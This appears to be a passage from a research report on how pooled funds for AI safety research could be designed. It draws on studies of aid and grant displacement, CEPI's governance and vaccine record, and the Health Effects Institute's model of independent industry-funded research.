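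Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own research, scoring the closest about one point lower than the most distant. Random assignment makes this result more reliable than the one on novelty. If AISI's staff behaved the same way, they would have been easier on economists than on fellow alignment researchers, which would make the list more varied. But Krieger and Nanda found that experts gave $4.70 to $7.70 more to projects in their own area. It isn't clear which result applies to AISI.

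The applicants differed too. The Alignment Project attracted roughly eight times as many applications as the AI Safety Fund. AISI explicitly wanted researchers from other disciplines, so the wording of its call probably affected who applied as well as who won grants.

Luck also matters, especially in a list of only 11 grants. Review panels agree so little that another competent panel might have replaced several of the AI Safety Fund's winners. Changing two grants could have removed all the work on groups of agents.

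### The missing rejections

Seven of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grants were for measurement, but this doesn't show whether the selectors favored such work unless we also know the subjects of the proposals they rejected. Suppose the fund received 100 proposals. If 64 were for measurement, the selectors showed no preference for it. If only 30 were, measurement proposals had a 23% chance of success and the others about 6%.

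Even a count of rejected proposals by subject wouldn't reveal disagreement between funders. The best place to look for it would be the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals, because AISI had already judged them promising and partners could score them separately. A researcher could compare proposals with the same average score and check whether those that divided the partners were rejected more often than those that everyone quite liked. If so, that would be good evidence of drift. If the divisive proposals were funded just as often, the coalition probably let strong support from some partners outweigh the doubts of others.

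This test would still miss projects that changed before the final vote. The AISI staff who advised shortlisted teams could have made a risky proposal safer or a vague one more ambitious. It would also miss researchers who read the call, guessed that a coalition including developers wouldn't pay for their idea, and didn't apply.

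## Statistical studies of displaced funding

To measure additionality, researchers have to estimate what other funders would have spent without a given contribution. Nobody appears to have done this for AI safety. Economists have tried it for foreign aid, medical research and charities, and their estimates range from almost complete displacement of other funding to contributions that attract more of it.

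### How to measure what didn't happen

Suppose a health ministry receives $10 million from a foreign donor and spends $4 million less of its own money than the year before. The aid may have caused the cut, but a recession could also have caused it, or the donor may have given the money because the ministry was already short of funds.

The usual method is panel regression, which uses data on many countries or charities over many years. It compares each one with itself over time, so permanent differences such as geography don't distort the result. Researchers can also adjust for changes they have measured, such as economic growth, but not for changes they haven't. A new epidemic, for example, might bring in aid and also push the government to spend more, which would hide any displacement.

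An instrumental variable is something that changes the amount of outside money but has no other effect on the recipient's own spending. If a donor country halved its aid budget after an election at home, the change in the recipient's own spending would show the effect of aid, as long as the election didn't affect the recipient in any other way. Good instruments are rare, and no statistical test can prove that one is valid.

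Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment instead, where chance or an arbitrary rule decides who gets the money. Field experiments, in which researchers randomise the funding themselves, give the most reliable answers. But they are practical mainly for small gifts, because donors are unlikely to choose at random which government gets $100 million.

### The dispute over health aid

*Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. It found that for every $1 of health aid a government received, the government cut its own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14. The lower estimates, $0.43 and $0.46, come from two different sets of spending data. The higher ones, $1.01 and $1.14, also account for how one year's budget carries over into the next. Even at $0.43, a donor has to give about $1.75 to raise total government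 health spending by $1.

By contrast, governments spent $0.58 to $1.72 more of their own money for each $1 of aid that went to charities and other private bodies. Lu and colleagues couldn't explain the increase.

About a third of the World Health Organization's figures and a quarter of the International Monetary Fund's were missing, so the team had to estimate them, and the two sources often disagreed. But the main dispute was about cause and effect. Donors may give more health aid to governments that spend little on health, which would produce the same pattern without any displacement.

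Lu and colleagues tried to rule this out by using past values of their own data as instruments. David Roodman, an economist who wrote a popular program for this method, objected that they had used too many instruments, which weakens the test for invalid ones. He could not check this until January 2012, when he got the data and code. In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), he reports that the instruments began to fail the test when he cut their number. He accepted that the correlation might be real and disputed only its cause.

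Another economist, Nicolas Van de Sijpe, identifies a different problem in CSAE's *Fungibility and off-budget aid*. Some aid never passes through the government's accounts. Lu and colleagues calculated a government's own health spending by subtracting the aid it received from its total health spending. Suppose a government spends $100 million of its own money on health, and a donor builds a $10 million hospital without involving it. The government's accounts still show $100 million, but if the donor's records list the hospital as aid to the government, the calculation gives $90 million, wrongly suggesting that the government cut its own spending by $10 million.

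When Van de Sijpe allowed for such aid in the same data, he often found little or no displacement. In *The fungibility of health aid*, Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon replied that he had overstated this. They added 23 countries and four years to the data, used methods meant to deal with the accounting problem, and still found significant displacement.

In a third critique, published in May 2012, two Stanford doctors, Batniji and Bendavid, argued that a few extreme data points had produced the original result, but they retracted the article the next month because of errors in their own model. In a later essay, *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), they accept that displacement happens but point out that it varies, and that in some countries domestic health spending rose along with aid. They suggest that governments may be less likely to cut spending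 when aid extends a programme than when it pays for something the government already funds.

The newest study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. Federspiel and Borghi found that a 1% rise in health aid through the public sector was followed by a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending, relative to the size of the economy. These governments spent on average about six times as much on health as they received in such aid. At those averages, the fall is about 16 cents per dollar of aid in the following year, and about 50 cents in the long run if the effect builds up as the model implies. But the result disappears when they measure spending per person, and some changes to the model's settings also remove it.

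| Study | Cut in a government's own health spending for each extra $1 of aid |
|---|---|
| Farag and colleagues, low-income countries | $0.14 |
| Lu and colleagues, immediate effect | $0.43 to $0.46 |
| Lu and colleagues, long-run effect | $1.01 to $1.14 |
| Dieleman and Hanlon | $0.62 |
| Federspiel and Borghi, converted to dollars | About $0.16 the next year, $0.50 in the long run |

The $0.62 estimate comes from *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2013), which analysed increases in aid separately from decreases. Governments cut their own spending when aid rose, but there was no clear sign that they restored it when aid fell. The estimate for decreases is so uncertain that full replacement remains possible. If the asymmetry is real, though, temporary aid can leave a programme with less money than it had at the start.

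Some displacement seems likely when money goes to a body whose budget somebody else controls. The average amount displaced is much less certain, and an average across a hundred governments is a poor guide to how much any one of them will displace.

### Does public research money displace private money?

The evidence on research spending is more encouraging. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed the older studies and found that about a third reported public money replacing private research spending. Most of the rest suggested that public money leaves private spending unchanged or raises it.

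*Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research*, by Sussex, Feng and colleagues, tracked British spending in ten disease areas from the 1980s onwards. Each additional £1 from government or charities was associated with an additional £0.83 to £1.07 of research spending by drug companies in the UK, some of it decades later. A 1% rise in government funding was associated with a 0.66% rise in company spending. A 1% rise in charity funding, which was a smaller sum because charities had the smaller budget, was associated with a 0.21% rise.

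Nobody publishes how drug companies divide their British research spending between diseases, so the team inferred it from the subjects of papers with company authors. A more serious problem is that a promising discovery could lead governments, charities and companies to spend more on the same disease. The model adjusts for worldwide drug sales, but not for scientific promise.

Estimates for the whole economy are higher. DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) relies on a finding from Oxford Economics' *The relationship between public and private R&D funding* (2020) that £1 of public research spending leads to £2 of private research spending in the long run. DSIT considered a newer estimate of £3 to £4 but kept the lower one until better data are available.

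The UK government's *To what extent does public R&D leverage private capital investment?* (2025) describes a panel regression on 35 rich countries that uses the same general method as the health aid studies. Research that foreign governments paid for and carried out abroad seemed to raise British business investment about as much as British public research did. Some effect is plausible because ideas cross borders, but the similar size suggests that the model may partly reflect worldwide investment trends, which is a reason for caution about the health aid results too.

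These studies also measure something different from displacement between funders. A drug company spends more after public research because the research has given it something to develop. If an Alignment Project grant produced a good method for monitoring AI agents, a developer might likewise hire engineers to build the method into its products. The developer might also use it to sell more capable agents sooner. Both responses would count as extra private research in the British figures, but only the first adds to safety work.

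### Charities that stop asking

A grant can also reduce the recipient's efforts to raise other money. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Payne used data on more than 8,000 American charities and found that government grants crowded out other donations by about 75%. According to NBER's summary, *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a charity that received a $1,000 grant spent $141 less on fundraising, which cost it about $757 in donations. Apart from this effect, donors gave about $41 more.

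*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2013) found almost the opposite in Britain. The researchers studied charities that had applied for lottery money and received the same score on the formal criteria. The funder probably broke these ties for reasons unrelated to quality, so the researchers could treat the grants as close to random. Small charities that won grants survived longer and attracted more income from other sources. Across all the charities, the researchers found no crowding out, and the benefits could last several years.

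The British comparison is more convincing because the winners and losers were so alike. But both results may be right, since a large charity with a fundraising department can cut back its fundraising, whereas a small one may gain mostly from the reputation and staff that a grant brings.

AI safety groups raise most of their money from a few professional grantmakers rather than from the public. If a team wins a grant from AISI and stops applying to Coefficient Giving, Coefficient can give the money to another team. In that case, the AISI grant has displaced other income for the first team but not for the field as a whole. By contrast, when a charity sends fewer fundraising letters to ordinary donors, the gifts it would have raised may not be made at all.

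### Matching and lead gifts

Karlan and List (2007) tested matching offers in letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American political nonprofit. Some letters offered to match each dollar given with $1, $2 or $3. The offer raised the share of people who gave by 22% and the money raised per letter by 19%, not counting the match. The $2 and $3 matches worked no better than the $1 match, which is strange if donors were responding to a lower price. The offer may have worked mainly by showing that a rich donor believed in the cause.

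Huck and Rasul (2011) separated the two explanations with an appeal to more than 20,000 customers of the Bavarian State Opera. A donor had committed €60,000 to a project for children. Some letters didn't mention the donor, some announced the gift, and others offered it to match new donations. A similar share of people gave in each group, but the size of their gifts differed.

| What the letter told people | Average gift | Average gift plus match |
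|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the donor | €74 | €74 |
| A donor has given €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| The donor will add 50 cents per euro | €101 | €152 |
| The donor will add a euro per euro | €92 | €185 |

The matches' higher figures in the last column include money from the same €60,000. Suppose 100 people respond. With a simple lead gift, the project gets €60,000 from the donor and €13,200 from everyone else. With a one-to-one match, the others give €9,200. The project then gets €69,200 in total if the donor gives the full €60,000 regardless, but only €18,400 if the donor keeps whatever isn't used for matching.

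People take a lead gift as a sign that the project is worth supporting, but they must still pay the full amount of anything they want to add. Under a match, they can add the same amount with a smaller gift, so some give less.

This may not apply to institutions, which have staff to judge a programme's quality and so depend less on such signals. The Alignment Project's later partners may have been responding to the first partners' money, as people do to a lead gift, but by then they could also see how many good projects AISI couldn't fund.

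### What carries over to AI safety

The health aid studies are most relevant to the government's share of a coalition's funding. A finance ministry that sees companies and foundations paying for alignment research could give AISI less the next year, as some finance ministries seem to have done with health. There is no public evidence that the British Treasury has done this. A coalition could reduce the risk by securing a multi-year commitment from the public partner before announcing the others' contributions.

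If the asymmetry that Dieleman and Hanlon found is real, it is also a reason to want long commitments from developers. A philanthropy that moves its money elsewhere when a developer arrives will have made new promises by the time the developer leaves.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI safety. A panel regression needs many independent funders and many years of data, while AI safety has one dominant funder and a few recent joint programmes. That funder's response to a new partner is a matter of policy, so its staff could simply describe it. Fast-growing budgets can also hide displacement, and a shortage of reviewers can delay it until a philanthropy has hired more staff.

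### Following the near misses

The British lottery study suggests a better approach. A fund could compare the proposals it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, and check two years later who else had funded them. Review panels agree so little about which proposals are good that the two groups would probably be similar initially.

Suppose each winner received £450,000 from the fund and £70,000 from elsewhere, while each near miss raised £250,000 elsewhere. Each winner then had £520,000, or £270,000 more than a near miss. The grant was 60% additional for the project, because other funders would have provided the remaining £180,000 without it.

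The Alignment Project would be a good place to try this. It shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, so AISI could compare the 20 applications just above the funding line with the 20 just below it. A comparison of that size could distinguish large displacement from small, but not 40% from 50%. If the share of a project's budget that others cover typically varies by 40 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 25 points.

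Researchers would also have to ask the other funders how AISI's decisions affected their other grants. If Coefficient funded a project that AISI had rejected, it may have turned down another one. If AISI's grant saved Coefficient money, Coefficient may have spent it on other safety work. Because there are so few funders, a few interviews would cover most of the money.

The study would measure what the fund's grants added, but not what each partner added to the fund, because that depends on the partner's own spending plans. AISI's ranking could still show which projects depended on the money that arrived in February.

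None of the joint programmes appears to have published the data for such a study. AISI has released the number of shortlisted applications, but not the names, scores or later funding of the 41 it turned down. The Frontier Model Forum has listed only the AI Safety Fund's winners. Rejected applicants may not want to be named publicly, but a fund could ask on the application form for permission to share scores with researchers in confidence and to contact the team again. It could also draw lots among proposals with equal scores, which would make the comparison a randomised experiment at almost no cost.

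## The record of CEPI and other global health pooled funds

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has pooled research money since 2017 on a far larger scale than any joint programme in AI safety. The governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum set it up after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Scientists had promising Ebola vaccines before that epidemic, but no company expected to earn enough from them to finish the work. CEPI pays companies and universities to develop vaccines that the market neglects.

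### A board on which funders are a minority

Under CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025), the board has 12 voting members. The governments and international organisations that fund CEPI elect three, and the foundations and other nonprofits that fund it elect one. The board elects the other eight, who serve as individuals. A board committee nominates these independent members and, according to CEPI (2026), considers their skills, experience, geography and gender.

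Most decisions need a simple majority, so the independents can outvote the funders eight to four. Borrowing money, merging with another organisation or dissolving CEPI takes nine votes, which lets the four funders block these steps if they vote together. The drawback is that the independents choose their own successors and can serve for ten years, so they answer mainly to each other.

Companies have no reserved seats on CEPI's board. The interim board of 2016 included representatives of industry, according to CEPI (2016). Today CEPI lists industry among the areas of expertise of its independent board members, who don't represent their employers. A company that paid into CEPI's general fund could apparently join the Investors Council, where funders meet, but couldn't stand for any of the council's four board seats.

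CEPI's conflict rules are strictest for its scientific advisers, who help the board decide which diseases to prioritise and which developers to fund. An adviser with a conflict on an issue may not take part in the discussion or decision, and doesn't receive the documents either (CEPI, 2023). Board members must declare their interests and try to avoid conflicts, although the board can authorise a conflict.

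### What the investors keep for themselves

If CEPI's chief executive wants to commit more than $100 million to a single investment, the Investors Council must approve it before the board makes the final decision.

CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) require a majority of votes and a majority of contributions for this. Contributions from the current strategy period count in full, and those from earlier periods count at half. Suppose five investors are voting on a $120 million vaccine trial (all amounts in millions of dollars).

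| Investor | Earlier periods | Current period | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| B | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| E | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A has 60% of the weighted money, so the trial can't go ahead without its support, even if the other four funders all vote for it. But A also needs two allies to get three of the five votes. A dominant funder can therefore block a very large investment but can't approve one alone.

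Investors also lose their votes when they stop paying. An investor belongs to the council only while its binding commitment lasts. An investor that misses a payment can attend as an observer for up to six months, but can't vote or receive board papers. If an investor with a board seat doesn't sign a new agreement within three months of the old one expiring, its board member automatically resigns.

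These rules partly address the problem of funders threatening to leave. An investor can still refuse to join the next period, but it loses its influence while it decides. The rules also make CEPI's general fund more attractive than a side agreement, because only contributors to the general fund get a seat on the council.

### Turning pledges into cash

The World Bank is trustee of funds that support several global health bodies, and its *Establishment of a Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response* lists CEPI among them. In a financial intermediary fund, the Bank receives, holds and transfers donors' money while another body decides how to spend it. The Bank can attend CEPI's board meetings but has no vote.

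Governments often prefer to promise money over many years, but vaccine trials need it early. Gavi, a partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, worked out a solution with the International Finance Facility for Immunisation. A donor pledges a series of payments to the facility, which sells a bond backed by the pledge and passes the proceeds through Gavi to CEPI. The donor's payments then repay the bondholders.

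For example, a government that pledged £10 million a year for ten years could support a bond worth about £81 million today at 4% interest. CEPI would get £19 million less than the government pays, but would have the money when it needed it. An AI safety fund could use the same method if it had binding pledges and enough good projects. The interest would probably seem worth paying to anyone who expects the next few years to matter most for AI safety. However, a coalition that raised money faster than its reviewers could award it would pay interest on money it wasn't using.

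### From a list of threats to a contract

CEPI first prioritized Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. It invited proposals in January 2017 and announced its first contract about 14 months later, in March 2018. The contract, for up to $37.5 million, went to Themis, an Austrian company that was developing vaccines against Lassa and MERS. This first round took longer than either of the AI Safety Fund's open calls.

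In August 2026 CEPI awarded the Egyptian company Minapharm up to $16.5 million for a vaccine against Bundibugyo ebolavirus, a relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic. Under the *Terms of Reference* (2025) for CEPI's internal portfolio board, the board first endorses new investments such as this one, with technical advice from a committee on vaccine development and, where necessary, from the outside scientific advisers. Final approval depends on the size of the award.

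| Size of a single investment | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | The board's Executive and Investment Committee, unless the chief executive has authority to decide |
| $50 million to $100 million | The board, unless it has delegated the decision |
| More than $100 million | The Investors Council, then the board |

CEPI (2026) approved terms in March that set the $50 million limit. Minapharm's award is well below the limit, so the investors as a group had no vote on the award. The whole Alignment Project, at about $36 million, would also have been small enough for the committee to approve.

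A contract doesn't guarantee that CEPI will support a vaccine all the way to a licence. At each "stage gate", the technical committee recommends whether the project should continue and the internal portfolio board decides. CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) says that the Minapharm funding covers laboratory work and a first trial in people, which will test safety and the immune response. If the vaccine produces no useful immune response, CEPI has a clear reason to stop.

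### COVID-19

CEPI's choice of MERS had an unplanned benefit. The World Health Organization learned of an outbreak in China on 31 December 2019. By 23 January 2020, CEPI had announced three projects to develop COVID-19 vaccines, according to CEPI (2021). It could do this in 23 days partly because it had already funded work on MERS and on vaccine technologies that developers can adapt to new viruses.

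Moderna was one of the first three recipients, and its vaccine became one of the most widely used in the world. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests. Inovio, the third, never got a licence for its vaccine. One success in three is a good result for early vaccine research, and it would have been hard to pick Moderna in advance. CEPI later put far more money into the vaccines from Oxford University and Novavax, and both reached the market.

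CEPI says it was the first funder of nine COVID-19 vaccine developers and played "a key role" in cutting development from years to between 12 and 18 months. Being first doesn't establish how much difference the money made. The American government spent far more on Moderna and was already working with the company, so its vaccine would very likely have existed without CEPI. CEPI's money may have mattered more to developers that had no rich government backing them.

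In the studies of health aid, the worry was that ministries would cut their own budgets. CEPI mostly pays developers, so the main risk is instead that it funds work they would have done anyway. That risk is small for Lassa fever, which offers little profit, and larger for a pandemic in which every rich country wants to buy vaccines.

In response to an external review in 2021, CEPI (2021) promised to monitor risks more consistently and to review how it governs its investments as a portfolio. It also planned to work more with partners in poorer countries and to appoint scientific advisers who better matched its range of activities. The portfolio review is a little surprising, since choosing and managing a portfolio is CEPI's main job, but CEPI had grown very quickly during the pandemic.

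### The access policy

CEPI's worst public dispute was over what it should demand from companies in return for its money. Its first access policy, adopted in 2017, set fairly detailed terms on prices, data and what would happen if a company abandoned a vaccine. Vaccine companies objected to some of them. In December 2018 the board replaced the policy with a much shorter statement of principles and left the details to individual contracts.

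Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, and other critics thought CEPI had given in to industry, and they objected to how the board made its decision. In Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens*, one critic complained that people who would normally speak for developing countries "were not present at the board meeting". Gagandeep Kang, an Indian scientist on the board, replied that members had discussed the documents extensively in person, by email and by phone. She thought the shorter policy stated CEPI's commitment clearly and that the board should trust managers to negotiate good contracts.

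CEPI had a reasonable case for flexibility. A company with a profitable vaccine business can refuse terms that a small biotechnology firm would accept, and a strict policy has no effect if no company agrees to it. But outsiders had to trust CEPI about contracts they mostly couldn't read, when they could have checked a detailed public policy.

The pandemic tested the argument two years later. CEPI had helped set up COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. Moderna, one of CEPI's first grant recipients, didn't agree to supply COVAX until May 2021, months after it had started delivering to rich countries. CEPI's early grant to Moderna was small, so stricter terms might have driven the company away without producing any extra doses. Still, the critics were right that general principles gave CEPI little power over a company whose product was in such demand.

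Ravelo (2022), in *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*, reported that an external review had recommended that CEPI give civil society and poorer countries more of a voice. The committee that advises CEPI on fair access normally had five members but was down to three, including Kang. In June 2022 CEPI was preparing to appoint more.

### Ebola again, and the next five years

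CEPI is responding to an epidemic that looks much like the crisis that led to its creation. Bundibugyo ebolavirus had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 13 September 2026, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus still had no licensed vaccine. CEPI is supporting five vaccine candidates, including Minapharm's, and has added $3.9 million for research that will help doctors track the epidemic and plan vaccine trials.

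It would be harsh to call this a failure, because Bundibugyo had caused only small outbreaks before, and a fund that must choose a few diseases will sometimes choose the wrong ones. CEPI also reacted within days of the declaration of an international emergency. But a single list of priorities leaves gaps, even when good scientists draw it up. CEPI's new strategy reduces its dependence on the list by preparing for whole families of viruses and investing in technologies that developers can adapt quickly. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

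CEPI is still raising money for that strategy, CEPI 3.0, which runs from 2027 to 2031. Even a pool with a good record has to ask its funders for money again every few years. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the UK pledged a total of $240 million (CEPI, 2026). That total consists of $106 million from Norway and up to $134 million from the UK, and includes nothing for Ethiopia, whose pledge has no published amount. CEPI was seeking another $2.5 billion.

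Outside its pandemic work, CEPI also helped the company Valneva develop Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine. American regulators approved it in November 2023 but suspended its licence in August 2025 because of serious side effects.

### Votes for recipients, and money with conditions

The Global Fund, which funds work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gives recipients much more power than CEPI does. Donors hold half of its 20 voting board seats, including one for companies and one for foundations. Developing countries and civil society, including people living with the diseases, hold the other half. A decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so four members of either group can block it if everyone votes.

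This would have answered one complaint about CEPI's access policy, because the people who needed the vaccines could have stopped the change. It would be harder to apply to AI safety. If the recipients were the researchers who get grants, they would be voting on money they compete for. The people who bear the risks are a better equivalent of the Global Fund's patients, but that group includes almost everyone, and it isn't obvious who should speak for them. A coalition could at least give some seats to countries that have no frontier developers.

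World Bank trust funds are an example of donors attaching more conditions to their money. *Investigation of Norway's development assistance through the World Bank's trust funds*, a report by Norway's state auditor, Riksrevisjonen, defines these funds as a way to send aid through an administrator for a specific purpose. Its chart appears to show that Norway's earmarked funding to the Bank rose from 1.4 billion kroner in 2009 to 3.3 billion in 2020, while its core funding, which the Bank's ordinary governing bodies control, rose from 0.9 billion to 1.3 billion.

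Each earmark may make sense to its donor, but together earmarks can shift an organisation's work away from what its governing bodies would choose. In a 2011 review, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that the Bank's trust funds could be useful but that the Bank had accepted them piecemeal. The group recommended moving more of the money into larger "umbrella" funds with several donors and common management. An AI safety coalition therefore has a reason to prefer broad earmarks, such as interpretability, to earmarks for one method or one institution.

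The Norwegian auditor also describes three funds in which the World Bank holds the money, runs the secretariat and helps carry out the projects or manage the grants. This gives the Bank a stake in how the funds spend their money. AISI would face the same conflict of interest if it won grants from a programme it ran.

### What an AI safety fund could copy

CEPI's most useful feature for AI safety is probably that it separates funding from governance. A coalition that included OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments could give eight of twelve board seats to people who work for none of them, and bar companies from the other four. The companies could still contribute money, advice and access to models. The Frontier Model Forum has almost the opposite arrangement, with a board of company appointees.

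Finding eight independent directors would be the hard part for an AI safety coalition. CEPI can recruit from public health, finance and a large vaccine industry, including its retirees. Many experts in frontier AI work for a developer, own shares in one or hope for a grant. A coalition might have to accept some directors with less technical knowledge and rely on a separate scientific committee, adopting CEPI's rule that advisers with a conflict of interest don't see the papers.

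CEPI's approval thresholds would also work for an AI safety fund, with smaller amounts. Staff could approve ordinary grants quickly, and the funders would vote only on the few that took up a large part of the budget. Under CEPI's double majority, though, a funder that supplied more than half the money would have a veto. Because Coefficient Giving dominates the field, a coalition might cap the share of the money that counts for any one funder in a vote.

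CEPI's speed in January 2020 came from contracts and relationships that already existed. An AI coalition could likewise agree on budgets and access terms with several testing teams in advance, then ask them to investigate any alarming model behavior. This would be much faster than opening a call for proposals after an incident.

CEPI's way of managing projects is harder to copy, because it depends on everyone wanting the same kind of product. A trial can usually show whether a vaccine protects people. Developers can agree that they want better tools to monitor AI agents, so a fund could support five tools, test them on the same set of hidden attacks and keep the best two. The fund couldn't do this with a mathematical theory of deception, since nobody knows what result should count as passing the first stage.

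Even for tools, AI safety has no equivalent of a medicines regulator, whose approval is enough for most purposes to establish that a product is safe and effective. AISI and its counterparts test models, but no agency licenses alignment methods. A medicines regulator can change its mind, as one did about the vaccine Ixchiq, but it relied on an established system for collecting reports of harm. A monitoring tool that worked on last year's models could fail on newer ones.

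Vaccine companies also don't create the viruses they target, so a company that CEPI pays has no reason to hide how dangerous Lassa fever is. It may still charge too much or give up on an unprofitable disease, and the access dispute shows that these companies bargain hard. A frontier developer, by contrast, has a reason to play down the dangers of its own model. It also controls access to that model, which gives it at least as much bargaining power as Moderna had. An AI coalition would therefore need to agree on minimum terms for access and publication before it negotiated with any developer, and make those terms public.

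### Proposals for global AI safety funds

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, proposed funding on CEPI's scale in September 2024. Their statement from a meeting in Venice called on states, philanthropists, companies and experts to create "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" for independent research. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development.

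The existing joint programmes fall far short of that. About 1% of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing and infrastructure is $400 million a year, seven times the combined total of the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call.

The statement gives more detail on verification than on governance, and doesn't set out a board, voting rules or shares for each country. Verification means ways for a government to check a developer's safety claims without learning the company's secrets. Such methods might later let one country check another's promises. Of the research in this field, verification may suit CEPI's approach best, because there is little commercial demand for it, several governments need the same tools, and experts could test a tool by trying to cheat it. China and the United States would each have to trust that the other hadn't weakened the result, which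 is a good reason to pay for the work through a fund that neither controls.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues compared one of their proposals, a partnership between governments and companies to develop advanced AI and spread its benefits, with Gavi and the Global Fund. They proposed a separate project for safety research, more like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project would bring researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power. They worried that it could draw safety researchers away from AI developers, and that developers might not want to share their models with it.

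There doesn't seem to be a detailed public proposal for an AI safety fund on CEPI's model, with a majority of independent board members and a portfolio of outside projects. Such a fund would avoid one of the problems that Ho and colleagues identified, because researchers could stay at their current institutions. It wouldn't solve the problem of access to models, and a fund with no developers on its board might find access harder to negotiate.

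## The record of neutral intermediaries holding industry research money

Car makers, an oil company and cigarette makers have all paid for research on harm from their own products, unlike the vaccine companies that work with CEPI. This put them in much the same position as a frontier developer that pays for tests of its models. Three American bodies stood between these companies and the researchers: the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, which studied BP's 2010 oil spill, and the Council for Tobacco Research. The first two earned a good reputation for independence, but the tobacco council became notorious, although it also had a board of outside scientists.

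### How the Health Effects Institute works

In the 1970s, car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fought over the health science behind new exhaust limits. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) started in 1980, and the EPA and the vehicle industry have typically each paid half of its core costs. *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (Greenbaum, 2012), written while Greenbaum ran HEI, describes the institute as an attempt to produce evidence that both sides could agree on.

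The industry and the head of the EPA must both approve the directors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), who can't be current employees of a sponsor. Each side can therefore block a candidate it considers hostile but can't install a friendly one without the other's consent. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor President Nixon had dismissed during Watergate. The directors appoint the scientific committees and, according to an HEI presentation, don't need sponsor approval to do so.

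Suppose the Health Effects Institute wants to find out whether exhaust from a new truck engine harms children's lungs. Its sponsors can suggest the topic and comment on the draft call for proposals. The institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar them from applying for the money, reviewing applications or taking part in funding decisions. Outside experts score the applications, a research committee chooses among the best, and the board approves the choice after checking how the committee made it.

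When the study ends, a review committee examines the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. Its members had no part in choosing or supervising the study. HEI publishes the report and commentary together, whether or not the researchers found any harm, and its contracts let it demand the underlying data. AISI kept staff who had helped an applicant off the panel that judged the application. HEI goes further by keeping a study's supervisors from reviewing it, because a committee that has spent years supervising a study also has a reason to think well of the results.

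The rules of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) have some exceptions. HEI "strongly discourages" committee members from applying for its money but doesn't forbid it, and it may include sponsors' employees on laboratory visits if they have the best expertise. Sponsors have more influence over topics than over results. HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) explains that HEI draws up its five-year plans with extensive advice from sponsors, who then use each plan to decide whether to renew their funding.

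### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI is best known for checking two studies by other researchers. Harvard's Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study that used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults found a 17% difference. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set its first limits on fine particles, which come mainly from burning fuel.

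Industry groups and members of Congress demanded Harvard's raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. James Ware, then acting dean of Harvard's public health school, also expected hostile analysts to comb through the data for anything they could attack, according to the school's *Prevailing winds* (2012).

Harvard and the cancer society instead asked HEI to organise a reanalysis, which the EPA and industry both supported. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team of analysts led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties helped the panel decide what to test. A different panel reviewed the team's work.

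The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports differences in death rates of 28% and 18% using the original methods, very close to the published figures. But the link between fine particles and deaths in the Six Cities data became much weaker when the reanalysis team allowed for the fall in pollution during the study, though it didn't disappear. Adding sulphur dioxide to the model also weakened the link in the cancer society data. The institute published all of these results with comments from the original researchers.

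Both sides had accepted HEI as the referee before anybody knew the result, which made the result harder to dismiss. But it didn't end the dispute. John Graham, a risk expert who was at Harvard during the dispute, approved of giving HEI the data, but 15 years later he still wanted Harvard to release it publicly. He had a point, since when one chosen team does the reanalysis, everybody else has to trust the choice. In 2017 James Enstrom, a longtime critic of the research, published a study that found no link between fine particles and early death. Inside Climate News reports that advisers to the EPA in the first Trump administration cited the study to question the evidence, and that the agency then declined to tighten its limits.

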